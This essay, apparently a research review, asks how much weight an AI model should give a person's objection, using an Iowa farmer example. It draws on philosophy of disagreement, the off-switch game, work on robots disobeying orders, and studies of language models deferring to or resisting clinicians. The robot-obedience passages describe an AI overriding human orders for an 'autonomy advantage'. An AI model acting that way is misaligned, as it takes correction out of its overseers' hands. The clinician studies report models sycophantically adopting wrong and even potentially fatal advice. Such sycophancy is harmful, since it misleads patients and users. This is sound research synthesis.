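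His principle allows people to dismiss some answers. If the friend's answer is $450, more than the whole bill, the first diner can remain almost fully confident that it is wrong. Christensen argues that the diner can reach this verdict without relying on their own sum. Checking a share against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend probably hasn't done it. A model could similarly dismiss an objection that conflicts with a very reliable check, if the check covers the case at hand. A planting calendar for central Iowa, for example, doesn't meet that standard for a claim about the lower half of one field.

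Kelly rejects the equal weight view because it makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two peers have the same evidence about some claim. One is 20% confident that it is true, which is what the evidence supports, and the other has misread the evidence and is 80% confident. The equal weight view moves both to 50%, and it would do the same if the evidence had supported 80%. Kelly's argument has three premises:

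1. What it is reasonable to believe depends on all of the evidence a person has.
2. After the disagreement, that evidence includes both the original material and the two opinions.
3. The equal weight view lets the two opinions alone settle the answer.

The view therefore ignores relevant evidence. Kelly adds that it would let two people confirm each other's mistakes. If the evidence supports 30% but one person arrives at 70% and the other at 90%, both would settle on 80% and count as reasonable.

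Kelly thinks that even a person who has read the evidence correctly shouldn't ignore everyone else. In one of his examples, a mathematician finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture and becomes almost certain that it is true. One colleague after another then examines the proof and mistakenly declares it unsound. The mathematician should still become less confident, because people can't be sure by introspection that they have reasoned well. On Kelly's "total evidence view", both the proof and the colleagues' verdicts count, and how much each counts depends on the case.

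The main question is whether being right can justify confidence when a person can't tell that they are right. Christensen imagines a doctor who has just worked out a patient's dose and then learns that she had earlier taken a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. She ought to have someone check the dose, even if she is in the 1% who still get them right. Kelly would agree that she should be less confident, but he thinks that correct reasoning still helps justify her confidence.

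Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, argues that anyone who holds the equal weight view should become less confident of it, because some philosophers who seem to be their peers reject it. According to *More Hope for Conciliationism* (2025), the response to such views has been largely negative since philosophers first proposed them. The debate is not settled, so a developer could not build either answer into a model as established fact.

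The dispute matters in practice because the two sides would have the model start from different prior odds. Suppose the model's reasoning about this field leaves it 99% sure of the plan, but only 80% of the plans it is that sure of turn out to be good. Elga and Christensen would have it start from 80%, and the farmer's objection would then stop the plan. If it started from 99%, the same objection would raise the chance of a bad plan to only about 4%, and the plan would go ahead. On Kelly's view, the model could start above 80% if its reasoning was sound, but not as high as 99%.

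Kelly's criticism concerns peers who have the same evidence, so it has less force in the farmer's case. The farmer has seen the lower half of his field every spring, and the model has never seen it. The model may have read all of its own evidence correctly and still have no reason to think he misread his. Christensen likewise says that people should change their beliefs when they have reason to think the other person has more evidence.

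### Replacing one's own reasons

In her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued for a stronger kind of deference, in which another person's belief replaces one's own reasons. According to Baril's review of *Epistemic Authority*, her argument runs as follows:

1. People can't check whether their senses, memory and reasoning are reliable without using them, so it is rational to trust them.
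2. Other people have similar faculties, and consistency requires treating like cases alike, so people should have some trust in others as well.
3. Sometimes a person judges conscientiously that believing what someone else believes will lead to beliefs that hold up better, on later reflection, than working the matter out alone. The other person is then an authority for them.
4. An authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons on the question, and isn't just one more reason to add to them. Zagzebski calls this preemption.

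She extended the argument to communities and to moral and religious authorities. She also held that the reason to believe an authority doesn't depend on what the authority believes, so we would have the same reason to believe the opposite if the authority had believed that.

If the farmer were an authority on his field in this sense, the model would accept that the lower half will stay waterlogged, without multiplying any odds or using the planting calendar and yield figures. This makes sense if he has already taken account of all the information the model has, because using it again would count the same facts twice. But the model may have information he lacks, for example that a contractor laid drainage pipes there last autumn.

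Elga's distinction between an "expert" and a "guru" helps with this problem. He treats his local weather forecaster as an expert, so if she puts the chance of rain at 60%, he does too. But if he has been secretly seeding the clouds, he should treat her as a guru and believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. In the same way, the model could tell the farmer about the pipes and ask whether he still expects standing water. Elga also thinks complete deference is rarely justified. If the forecaster predicted it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. This conflicts with Zagzebski's claim that the content of an authority's belief makes no difference.

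Baril doubts that trusting oneself gives one a reason to trust others. On Zagzebski's account, self-trust is rational because it resolves a conflict within the mind. Baril compares this to trusting oneself in order to win a cupcake, which would be no reason to trust anyone else, however similar their faculties. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) argues that preemption has particularly troubling results when a person already agrees with the authority, because they would have to give up good reasons for a belief they were going to keep anyway. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks what duties people still have towards those who know more than they do if preemption is false. One possible answer, based on the updating rule, is to give the authority's word a very high likelihood ratio and keep the other evidence.

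### When neither side can judge the other

A language model usually has almost no information about its user, and the user can't see how the model arrived at its plan. Each of these views works poorly in such cases.

Elga says he has no general answer to how far a person should trust a given adviser. He also describes disagreements in which there may be no answer. In one, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and nearly every related moral and political question. If Ann sets aside her views on all of these questions, she has no basis left for judging how reliable Beth is, and the equal weight view then gives no definite answer. The farmer and the model are better placed, because they agree on what a good crop is and on most of soil physics, and they can look at the lower half in June.

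Christensen is more definite. He thinks people should give a disagreement substantial weight even when they know little about the person who disagrees, unless they have reason to think that they themselves are much better informed or much less prone to error. A model might have such a reason about growing corn in general, but not about the drainage of this field.

Kelly treats another person's belief as evidence only to the extent that it reliably indicates the truth. If nobody knows how reliable it is, his view seems to imply that the original evidence should count for most, which would favour the model's plan. On Zagzebski's view, the farmer's belief always gives the model some reason to agree with him, but it can't replace the model's own reasons until the model has grounds for thinking that it would do better by believing him.

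If the model doesn't know how reliable a farmer is, it can still apply the updating rule by averaging over the kinds of farmer it might be talking to. Suppose half of all farmers object to 90% of bad plans and 20% of good ones, and the other half object to half of all plans, good or bad. An unknown farmer then has a 70% chance of objecting to a bad plan and a 35% chance of objecting to a good one, a ratio of 2. An objection therefore raises the chance that the plan is bad to one in three and makes acting worth about −3.3, so the model should still withdraw the plan. Not knowing how reliable a person is doesn't justify treating their objection as worthless. But the model needs a reasonable estimate of how common well-informed farmers are, and that estimate could also be wrong.

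### The value of letting someone stop a plan

So far the farmer has objected without being asked. A model that can act by itself, for example by sending instructions to a self-driving planter, also has to decide whether to give him the chance to object. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this decision with a simple game between a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how good its proposed action is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The payoff is 0 if the robot is switched off.

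If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than acting at once, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. A farmer who never made a mistake would allow the 80% of plans that are good and stop the rest, so waiting would be worth 8, compared with 2 for acting at once. The actual farmer stops 20% of good plans and allows 10% of bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 30 = 5.8.

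| How the farmer objects | Acting at once | Letting him veto |
|---|---|---|
| To every bad plan and no good ones | 2 | 8 |
| To 90% of bad plans and 20% of good ones | 2 | 5.8 |
| To half of each | 2 | 1 |

If the farmer objects to half of all plans at random, his vetoes halve the value of acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, in general, a robot that treats the human's choice as a chance event gains nothing by waiting for it. A model that wrongly treats the farmer as uninformative values his veto at 1 and acts without consulting him. Undervaluing a person's knowledge can therefore keep that person from objecting at all. The model then also misses the objections that might have shown that the farmer was reliable.

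Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the benefit of waiting as a gain minus a loss. The gain comes from the human stopping bad actions more often than good ones. The loss is what the robot would lose if the human stopped just as many actions at random. The farmer stops 34% of plans, so random vetoes would lose 0.34 × 2 = 0.68. His vetoes fall mostly on bad plans, which brings a gain of 4.48. The benefit is therefore 4.48 − 0.68 = 3.8, which equals the gap between 5.8 and 2.

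Waiting is sometimes the wrong choice. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car has a clear task and the child can't judge how well it is driving. A robot has less reason to wait when it is more certain and the human is less reliable. Designers might want to make robots very unsure of themselves, since overconfident robots would be hard to correct, but underconfident ones would achieve little. In simulations, robots created the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence.

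The robot in the game is unsure what the human wants, while the model knows that the farmer wants a good crop but doesn't know whether the lower half will drain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the off switch would still be useful if the robot knew the human's wishes exactly, because the human might know a crucial fact that the robot lacked. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that the original game also assumes the human knows how good the action is. The farmer has only a good idea of this, which is why his veto is worth 5.8 and not 8.

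### Robots that lack a feature the human uses

In the off-switch game, the human makes one decision. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and can obey or disobey each one. Every possible action has a set of features, such as a car's speed or the smoothness of its ride. The human cares about some features more than others, and the robot tries to infer these preferences from the orders. The human sometimes gives a poor order, but serious mistakes are rarer than trivial ones.

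If the robot's model of the human is accurate, the optimal robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. It does better unless the human's orders are perfect, because it learns what the human wants and can then override mistaken orders. The more errors the human makes, the more the robot eventually gains, although it learns more slowly from unreliable orders. Milli and colleagues call this gain, which requires the robot to disobey sometimes, the autonomy advantage.

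The result changes when the robot doesn't account for something the human cares about. In simulations with ten features, a robot that was missing some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. It can explain an order only by the features it knows about and human error, so when an order depends on a missing feature, it mistakes good judgment for error. Extra, irrelevant features had a milder effect. They made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

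The Iowa case has the same structure. Suppose a model represents a field by its region, the date and the average soil temperature. It has no feature for the lower half of the field, so it can't represent the farmer's reason for objecting, and he may seem to have none. The more his judgment depends on something the model leaves out, the less reliable he appears. This could explain the fourth part of the claim, but only by analogy, because the robots in the simulations learned preferences from orders, while a language model weighs remarks about the world. A language model can also learn of a missing feature if the farmer mentions it.

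Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to detect that it is missing something. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks for each one whether it would have obeyed if it had seen only that order. A robot that looks for the preferences that best explain the orders, with no prior expectations, should nearly always obey a single order. If it often would not, its list of features is probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, robots that used this test did better than robots without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Similarly, a language model could treat several objections that make no sense to it as a sign that it may be missing something about the field, before concluding that the farmer is unreliable.

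Robots of this kind also have some protection against undervaluing the human's orders. If they misjudge how error-prone the human is, the estimated strength of every preference changes by the same factor, so the best action stays the same. The optimal robot lacks this protection because it combines the orders with prior expectations. If it wrongly believes that the orders are almost random, it acts on its own expectations instead. A language model is exposed to the same mistake because it has a great deal of useful prior knowledge about corn and could not sensibly ignore it.

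### Deferring as a fixed rule

A developer could have the model stop whenever the person objects, regardless of what it thinks of that person. This would avoid the problem of estimating each person's reliability.

In the farmer example, a rule of always stopping raises the value of the outcome from 2 to 5.8 if the farmer is informative but the model thinks he isn't. If he is uninformative, the rule lowers the value from 2 to 1. When the model can't tell the two kinds of farmer apart, always stopping is better than always acting if more than about 21% of farmers are informative. A model that estimated this share correctly and weighted the outcomes by it would make the same choice without a rule. The rule is useful when the model's estimate is wrong, especially when the model can't detect the error, as with a missing feature. An outsider can also check more easily whether a model stopped than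 whether it weighed an objection fairly. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should eventually aim for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now robots should err on the side of obedience.

People may also have a right to stop a plan regardless of how reliable they are. The Iowa farmer, like the London financiers in Collins and Evans's example, has a say as an owner, so he may refuse to plant his crop even if his forecast is poor.

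Stopping, however, usually causes some loss. The calculation above assumed that it causes none, but corn planted too late yields less. If leaving the field unplanted meant a loss of 5 units, the informative farmer's veto would be worth 4.1 and the uninformative farmer's −1.5. More than about 62% of farmers would then have to be informative for the rule to beat always acting. In an emergency, stopping could be the most dangerous choice. A fixed rule also gives up the autonomy advantage, and it has to specify whose objections count. If the farmer says wait and his business partner says plant, the model must either judge which of them is more reliable or follow some other principle, such as ownership. Companies that publish rules for how their models should behave have to make such choices.

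The rule also covers only the model's actions, and most models that farmers consult just give advice. The farmer can already ignore advice, so a veto adds nothing. He needs the model to estimate honestly whether the lower half will drain. If the model applied the fixed rule to its opinions and agreed with every objection, it would be sycophantic, and he would learn nothing from its agreement. A model that controls a planter can stop when he objects and still tell him that it thinks the ground is fit. But to decide how confident it should now be, it has to estimate how much weight his objection deserves.

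## Whether professionals know what the model does not

The calculations above assumed that the Iowa farmer objects to 90% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. Real people's objections may be much less informative, and a model that gives little weight to someone with nothing to add is not making a mistake. Researchers have tested how much professionals add mostly by comparing the predictions of doctors, social workers and other experts with an algorithm's.

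### Formulas against experts

In a 1954 book, the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) recounts that even very simple formulas often did better. Meehl later wrote that no other controversy in social science had produced so many different kinds of study with such uniform results. According to Alur and colleagues, later research on medicine, hiring and university admissions also suggests that algorithms may be more accurate than experts.

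One likely reason is that irrelevant events affect human judgment. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) cites a study which found that judges gave juveniles longer sentences after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost.

Letting experts overrule a formula doesn't reliably help either. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a pattern in earlier studies of people overriding algorithms when they should not have. According to *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026), a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together often did no better than the better of the two alone.

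If this were the whole story, a model would often be right to give an expert's objection little weight. But most of these studies compare accuracy, and an expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still know something that it lacks. Alur and colleagues show this in their 2023 paper with a simple example:

*outcome = X + U + chance*

*expert's prediction = sign of X + sign of U + error*

X is recorded information, such as the date and the soil temperature, and U is something only the expert can see, such as how wet the lower half of a field is. The algorithm uses the exact value of X, while the expert notices only whether X and U are high or low and also makes random errors. The algorithm can then be much more accurate, even though it has no information about U. Comparing their accuracy therefore can't show whether the expert uses U or ignores it.

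### Pairing patients who look alike

To detect such knowledge, Alur and colleagues devised a test that doesn't require anyone to measure U:

1. Find pairs of cases that are identical, or nearly so, in everything the algorithm can see.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two judgments, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times.
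5. Work out how often the shuffled judgments did as well as the real ones.

If an expert relies only on the data the algorithm receives, swapping the expert's judgments between cases with identical data should not change how accurate the judgments are on average. If the real judgments are more accurate than almost all of the shuffled ones, the expert must have used other information to tell the cases apart.

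Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or gut. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates their risk from nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. Physicians can learn more by talking to the patient, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score leaves out blood thinners, and the patient's record may not mention them.

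The researchers treated each hospital admission as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and have to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

| Who decides on admission | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% |
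| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

On accuracy alone, the formula did better than the physicians. The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with the same values for all nine facts. In most pairs, swapping the physicians' decisions would have changed nothing, because they had made the same decision about both patients or both had the same outcome. In the other 44 pairs, the physicians had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. They had admitted the patient with the bad outcome in 42 of these pairs, compared with about 22 expected by chance.

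This is strong evidence that the physicians knew something that wasn't in the nine facts, but it doesn't show that a language model with the patient's full notes would lack the same information. Admission could also have affected the outcomes, since doctors can more easily give urgent treatment to someone already in hospital. The researchers think this effect is small because a different specialist usually decides on that treatment, and because their data include patients who came back.

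By the updating rule, the table also implies that a physician's disagreement should count for a lot when the model recommends admitting a patient, but for little when it recommends sending the patient home. Physicians were at least 15 times more likely to send home a patient who would have no bad outcome than one who would, but only about 1.3 times more likely to admit a patient who would have a bad outcome than one who wouldn't. These ratios are for all patients together, and they could differ among patients with the same score.

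### How much the extra knowledge adds

In their 2024 paper on the same patients, Alur and colleagues measured how much the physicians' knowledge improved predictions. They sorted patients into seven groups. Within these groups, simple decision trees with up to three yes-or-no questions about the recorded facts could no longer usefully tell patients apart, but physicians' decisions still helped to predict outcomes. When the researchers added those decisions to the predictions for 724 other patients, however, the average squared error fell only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a significant improvement.

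The physicians' judgment was most informative in one of the seven groups. If physicians had decided only for that group and a fixed rule had decided for the rest, the rule would have handled 86% of patients. Among patients who had no bad outcome, needless admissions would have fallen from 77% to 54%. But this policy would have admitted only 97.4% of the patients who did have a bad outcome, below the 99% minimum in medical guidelines.

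*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) found a similar pattern in 500 chest X-rays. It compared how well three radiologists and eight leading algorithms detected a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse in the same 148 images, and some of these were false alarms. Each radiologist recognised between 19% and 48% of those false alarms.

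The radiologists also missed some collapsed lungs. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 didn't. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, and so was right about 107 patients, one more than the algorithms. Another was right about only 97. The radiologists could distinguish images that the algorithms treated alike, but whether that helped depends on how much worse it is to miss a collapsed lung than to raise a false alarm.

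These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no private information about the patient. Their advantage came from skill at reading images, which may be partly tacit. The advantage may also be partly an artefact, because the researchers treated the majority vote of five other radiologists as the correct answer, and radiologists may share habits that the algorithms lack.

People without expert training can also have knowledge that a model lacks. In another of the paper's tests, volunteers looked at photographs of groups who had just tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. An algorithm that used 33 facts about each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, was right 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the best group of volunteers. But the volunteers' guesses helped to predict which groups had succeeded among photographs that the algorithm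 scored alike.

### Social workers and a missing allegation

Grimon and Mills studied professionals who could see an algorithm's prediction while they worked. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For 17 months, chance determined whether a team could see an algorithm's risk score for each reported family. The trial covered 4,681 children.

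The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. It relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection services and left out the new allegation, because the state's computers never received the text of incoming reports. The workers heard the allegation read aloud before they checked the score, which they were free to ignore. A clear allegation of sexual abuse could require an urgent visit even if the child had no history, and a complaint about a child with a long history and a high score might not amount to abuse or neglect under state law.

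When teams could see the score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07). An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046).

The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better which children to investigate, not by following the score. They investigated about as many families as before, roughly 30%, and didn't investigate high-scoring children more often. The children they didn't investigate came to less harm than similar children in the control group, although the evidence for this difference was weaker (p < 0.1). Among the children they did investigate, the share found to have an injury rose from 6% to about 11%. The teams' notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the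 score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how the new allegation fitted into it.

The trial randomised access to the score, so it is direct evidence that the algorithm helped the workers. The evidence that the workers improved on the algorithm is less direct, because the trial had no group of families for whom the algorithm alone decided. Such a group would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened in one, and concluded that workers with the score probably did better than the score alone would have.

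### What college advisers learned in meetings

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same kind of knowledge among college advisers. Georgia State University had randomly assigned 1,037 new students to either its usual advising or a more intensive programme, in which specially trained advisers met students regularly and used an algorithm's warnings about those who were struggling. After four years, students in the programme had grade averages 0.16 points higher, and after six years significantly more of them had graduated. Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions in the wider trial to find significant benefits.

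These results don't show whether the algorithm or the advisers made the difference. Schechtman and colleagues therefore examined the records of 5,269 meetings, in which advisers had noted what they did for each student. One student had a medical condition that made it hard to walk long distances, which a database of grades and test scores would not have shown. The adviser found a timetable with classrooms close together.

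The researchers call an action "expertly targeted" if it meets three conditions:

- It improves the student's results.
- The adviser chose it because of something the algorithm couldn't see.
- It helps this student more because of that hidden circumstance.

They then adapted the pairing test to ask whether an adviser's action was linked to a student's later results, among students whose recorded data looked alike. Five kinds of action passed this test, and from this they estimated that about two-thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly targeted with expertise. Advisers' written comments supported this, since they often mentioned money problems, career plans and personal circumstances.

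We can say only "plausibly" here. Schechtman and colleagues prove that no analysis of such records can establish expert targeting by itself, because different causes can produce identical data. An action might be linked to good results because it helps everyone, or because advisers chose it for students who would have done well anyway. A helpful action could also be linked to bad results if advisers saved it for students in the worst trouble. The bleeding study largely avoided this problem because it treated the physicians' decisions as predictions, whereas the advisers were trying to change what happened.

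### When extra knowledge changes the decision

Shah and colleagues argue that all these tests ask the wrong question for someone deciding whether to consult a human. What matters, in their view, is whether the person's knowledge would change the best decision. They measure this with a quantity called boundary regret, which is how much would be lost by keeping the model's original choice after hearing from the person:

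*BR = V(b′) − r(a, b′)*

Here b′ is the belief warranted after hearing from the person, and a is the action the model had chosen before. V(b′) is the expected value of the best available action given b′, and r(a, b′) is the expected value of a given b′. If a is still the best action, boundary regret is zero.

In the Iowa example, planting is worth about −11.2 after the farmer objects and waiting is worth 0, so boundary regret is 11.2. If he says nothing, planting remains the best choice and boundary regret is zero. He objects to 34% of plans, so average boundary regret is 0.34 × 11.2, or 3.8. This equals the model's gain in the earlier calculation from letting him veto its plans.

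The two figures match because of a theorem that Shah and colleagues adapted from decision theory and checked by computer. Averaged over everything the person might say, the model's belief after hearing the answer equals its belief before. The average value of the original action therefore stays the same, and any gain must come from switching to a different action. If the model had started with 98% confidence in its plan, the farmer's objection would not have changed the best choice, and his boundary regret would have been zero even though he knew just as much.

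Shah and colleagues tested the idea with chest X-rays. They paired an image-reading algorithm with five radiologists, each looking for five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. For each combination, they estimated how much the radiologist's answer improved the algorithm's prediction for each image, and how much boundary regret it produced. They calculated the correlation between the two. The algorithm, radiologists and images stayed the same, and only the value of each kind of correct answer changed.

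| What matters most | Chance of disease at which treating becomes the better choice | Average correlation | Combinations with any boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of correct answer equally | 1/2 | +0.48 | 25 of 25 |
| Finding disease, five times as much | 1/6 | −0.05 | 25 of 25 |
| Clearing healthy patients, five times as much | 5/6 | −0.11 | 7 of 25 |

When both kinds of correct answer counted equally, the radiologists' most informative answers also tended to be the most useful. When clearing healthy patients mattered most, this link disappeared. The figure of −0.11 is an average over only seven combinations, because in the other 18 the radiologist's answer never changed the best decision. Even among the images where the radiologist and the algorithm disagreed most, 97% had no boundary regret. The algorithm rarely gave a probability near 5/6, so the radiologist's answer seldom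 moved the probability across that threshold.

This affects how a hospital should use its experts' time. With radiologists limited to reviewing 10% of images, choosing images by their expected boundary regret achieved 88% of the greatest possible gain when the outcomes were valued equally, compared with less than half for choosing them by how much new information the radiologist was likely to add. When clearing healthy patients mattered most, no method gained more than a tiny amount.

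Boundary regret depends on a fixed list of actions and agreed values for their results. If the Iowa farmer could also plant only the upper half, a smaller change in belief might change the plan. Boundary regret also depends on accurate probabilities. In simulations, a systematic error in the algorithm's confidence could make boundary regret appear where there was none.

Undervaluing what a person knows therefore does immediate harm only when giving it the correct weight would have changed the decision. Otherwise the mistake could still matter later, for example if a neighbour then raises an independent objection and the two together should have stopped the plan.

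### Clinicians who disagree with language models

Most of the algorithms described so far produce a score and can't respond to an expert's reasons. Language models can, and researchers have tested how they respond to doctors' opinions. The two experiments below mostly used simulated doctors, and none of the doctors knew anything about the patient that wasn't in the text given to the model. The results therefore apply to private information only by analogy.

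The older experiment, by Sayin, Minervini and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Correct Physicians, Yet?*, used small models that are now long out of date. The models answered 445 yes-or-no questions about medical research abstracts after seeing a physician's answer. Sample conversations at the start of each prompt showed an assistant agreeing or disagreeing with physicians, and the researchers varied their order. All three outcomes occurred:

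- **Improving on the physician.** A physician who always answered "no" was right 38% of the time. After seeing those answers, a model called Mistral was right 64 to 74% of the time.
- **Following a mistake.** When the physician always gave a wrong answer with a plausible explanation, Llama 2 was right on at most 5% of questions. Without the physician it was right on about 80%.
- **Rejecting a correct view.** When the physician was right 95% of the time, Mistral was right only 46 to 71% of the time, although it scored 84% without any physician.

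Mistral would also have done better alone in the first case. The models seem to have learned a habit of agreeing or disagreeing from the sample conversations, and applied it whether or not the physician was right.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, though developers have since replaced many of these too. The study used 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models. Each model first listed possible diagnoses by itself, then saw the same case with a clinician's list and an instruction to do its own analysis.

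When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, models included it 20 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 improved. Some of this gain probably came from copying the list, as the researchers acknowledge. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, models included it 5 points less often on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell by 30 points, while the most resistant version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected.

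Models also copied dangerous advice. Doctors had rated some of the misleading clinician's suggested next steps as potentially fatal, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of these at least once in 20 attempts. Keeping only the steps that a model recommended in more than half of its attempts cut the average rate of repeating them, across all models, from 32% to 5%. But this filter also removed about a fifth of the good suggestions that models had taken from expert clinicians.

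Lopez and colleagues then had a clinician argue against the model's chosen diagnosis. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis when the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one when the model was right.

| Model | Wrong at first, accepted the correct argument | Right at first, accepted the wrong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
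| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

Llama and GPT-4o gave in to almost everyone. GPT-5 was more selective when it reasoned at length before answering. It was then about four times as likely to accept a correct argument as a wrong one, compared with about twice as likely without reasoning. But with reasoning, it also rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct arguments. The comparison between correct and wrong arguments is rough because each model faced the correct ones on cases it had got wrong, which were probably harder.

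A high rate of rejection doesn't prove that GPT-5 undervalued the clinicians, because the experiment fixed in advance what they argued for. A model that rejects most of clinicians' correct arguments will miss many chances to fix its mistakes if real clinicians who challenge it are usually right, but the same tendency to reject arguments protects patients if those clinicians are usually wrong.

Giving reasons had opposite effects on different models. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted 46% of wrong claims when they came with reasons and 17% when they were bare assertions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 43% with reasons and 74% without. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Sonnet may examine reasons critically but treat a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgment, though they didn't test this explanation. An expert who can't explain his judgment, like the Iowa farmer, might therefore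 persuade one model more easily than another, whether or not he is right.

Admitting doubt had a more consistent effect. When the researchers added a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning, all three models tested (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) recovered most or all of the accuracy they had lost to misleading lists. They still benefited from expert lists as much as before.

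## Models that hold to what they already believe

In Lopez and colleagues' study, GPT-5 had already chosen a diagnosis when the clinician began to argue. Its resistance to correct arguments may therefore have had little to do with who was arguing. A model can stick to an answer because it has already given it, or because new information conflicts with what it learned in training. Either way, it gives the new information too little weight, and the Iowa farmer meets the same resistance as anyone else. The experiments on this did not involve people with first-hand knowledge of a case, so they apply to the farmer only by analogy.

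### Loyalty to a first answer

People can't forget an answer they have just given, but a researcher can delete a model's answer from the conversation. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used this to measure how much a model's own answer influences it:

1. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers worked out its confidence from the probability it gave to each option.
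2. In a second prompt, they either showed the model its answer or replaced the answer with "xx".
3. The same prompt described advice from another AI model and gave that adviser's accuracy, from 50% (pure chance) to 100%. The adviser agreed, disagreed, or had its answer blanked out too.
4. The model gave its final answer.

The researchers invented the adviser, so they could choose its answers and its accuracy. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions under every combination of conditions. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when that answer was shown. When the adviser disagreed with the first answer, the rates were 85% and 39%.

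Kumaran and colleagues also compared the model's final confidence in its first answer with the confidence Bayes' rule would give. In the table, +0.21 means the model was 21 percentage points too confident on average.

| Adviser's answer | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Blanked out | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agreed | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagreed | −0.30 | +0.09 |

The model became far more confident when it could see its own first answer, even though that answer gave it no new information about the city. Disagreement lowered its confidence. When the first answer was hidden, disagreement moved the model's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would, compared with about 1.1 times for agreement.

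A likelihood ratio shows the size of this overreaction. An adviser who is right 70% of the time on a two-way choice will dispute 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, a ratio of about 2.3. A model should then switch only if it was less than 70% confident. Gemma had a 50% chance of switching when it had been 96% confident, which implies that it treated the ratio as about 24. For an adviser who is right half the time, the ratio should be 1, but Gemma treated it as more than 3.

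Both errors occur when the model can see its first answer, as it can in almost any real conversation. Kumaran and colleagues allowed for the boost from the visible answer and found that disagreement still moved the model's confidence twice as far as it should have. The two errors mostly cancelled out, leaving the model 9 points too confident. Testing only this condition would therefore show mild stubbornness but not the two errors that produce it.

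The researchers ran three more experiments to find out why the model tended to keep its earlier answer. To check whether it was just copying, they asked it which of two numbers was even, then presented the wrong answer as its own. The model corrected that answer about 75% of the time, so it was not just copying. They also invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt. The tendency was about as strong as before, although the model had learned nothing about these cities in training. But it disappeared when they told the model that the visible answer came from a different AI model. The model then changed the answer about a third of the time, whether or not the answer was visible.

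If a model sticks just as firmly to its answers about invented cities, which it has only just read about, then this tendency doesn't depend on what its training covered, and it should affect well-documented objections as much as the farmer's. The last experiment suggests that opening a new conversation and presenting the plan as someone else's would be an easy remedy, but nobody in the study tried this with a human objector.

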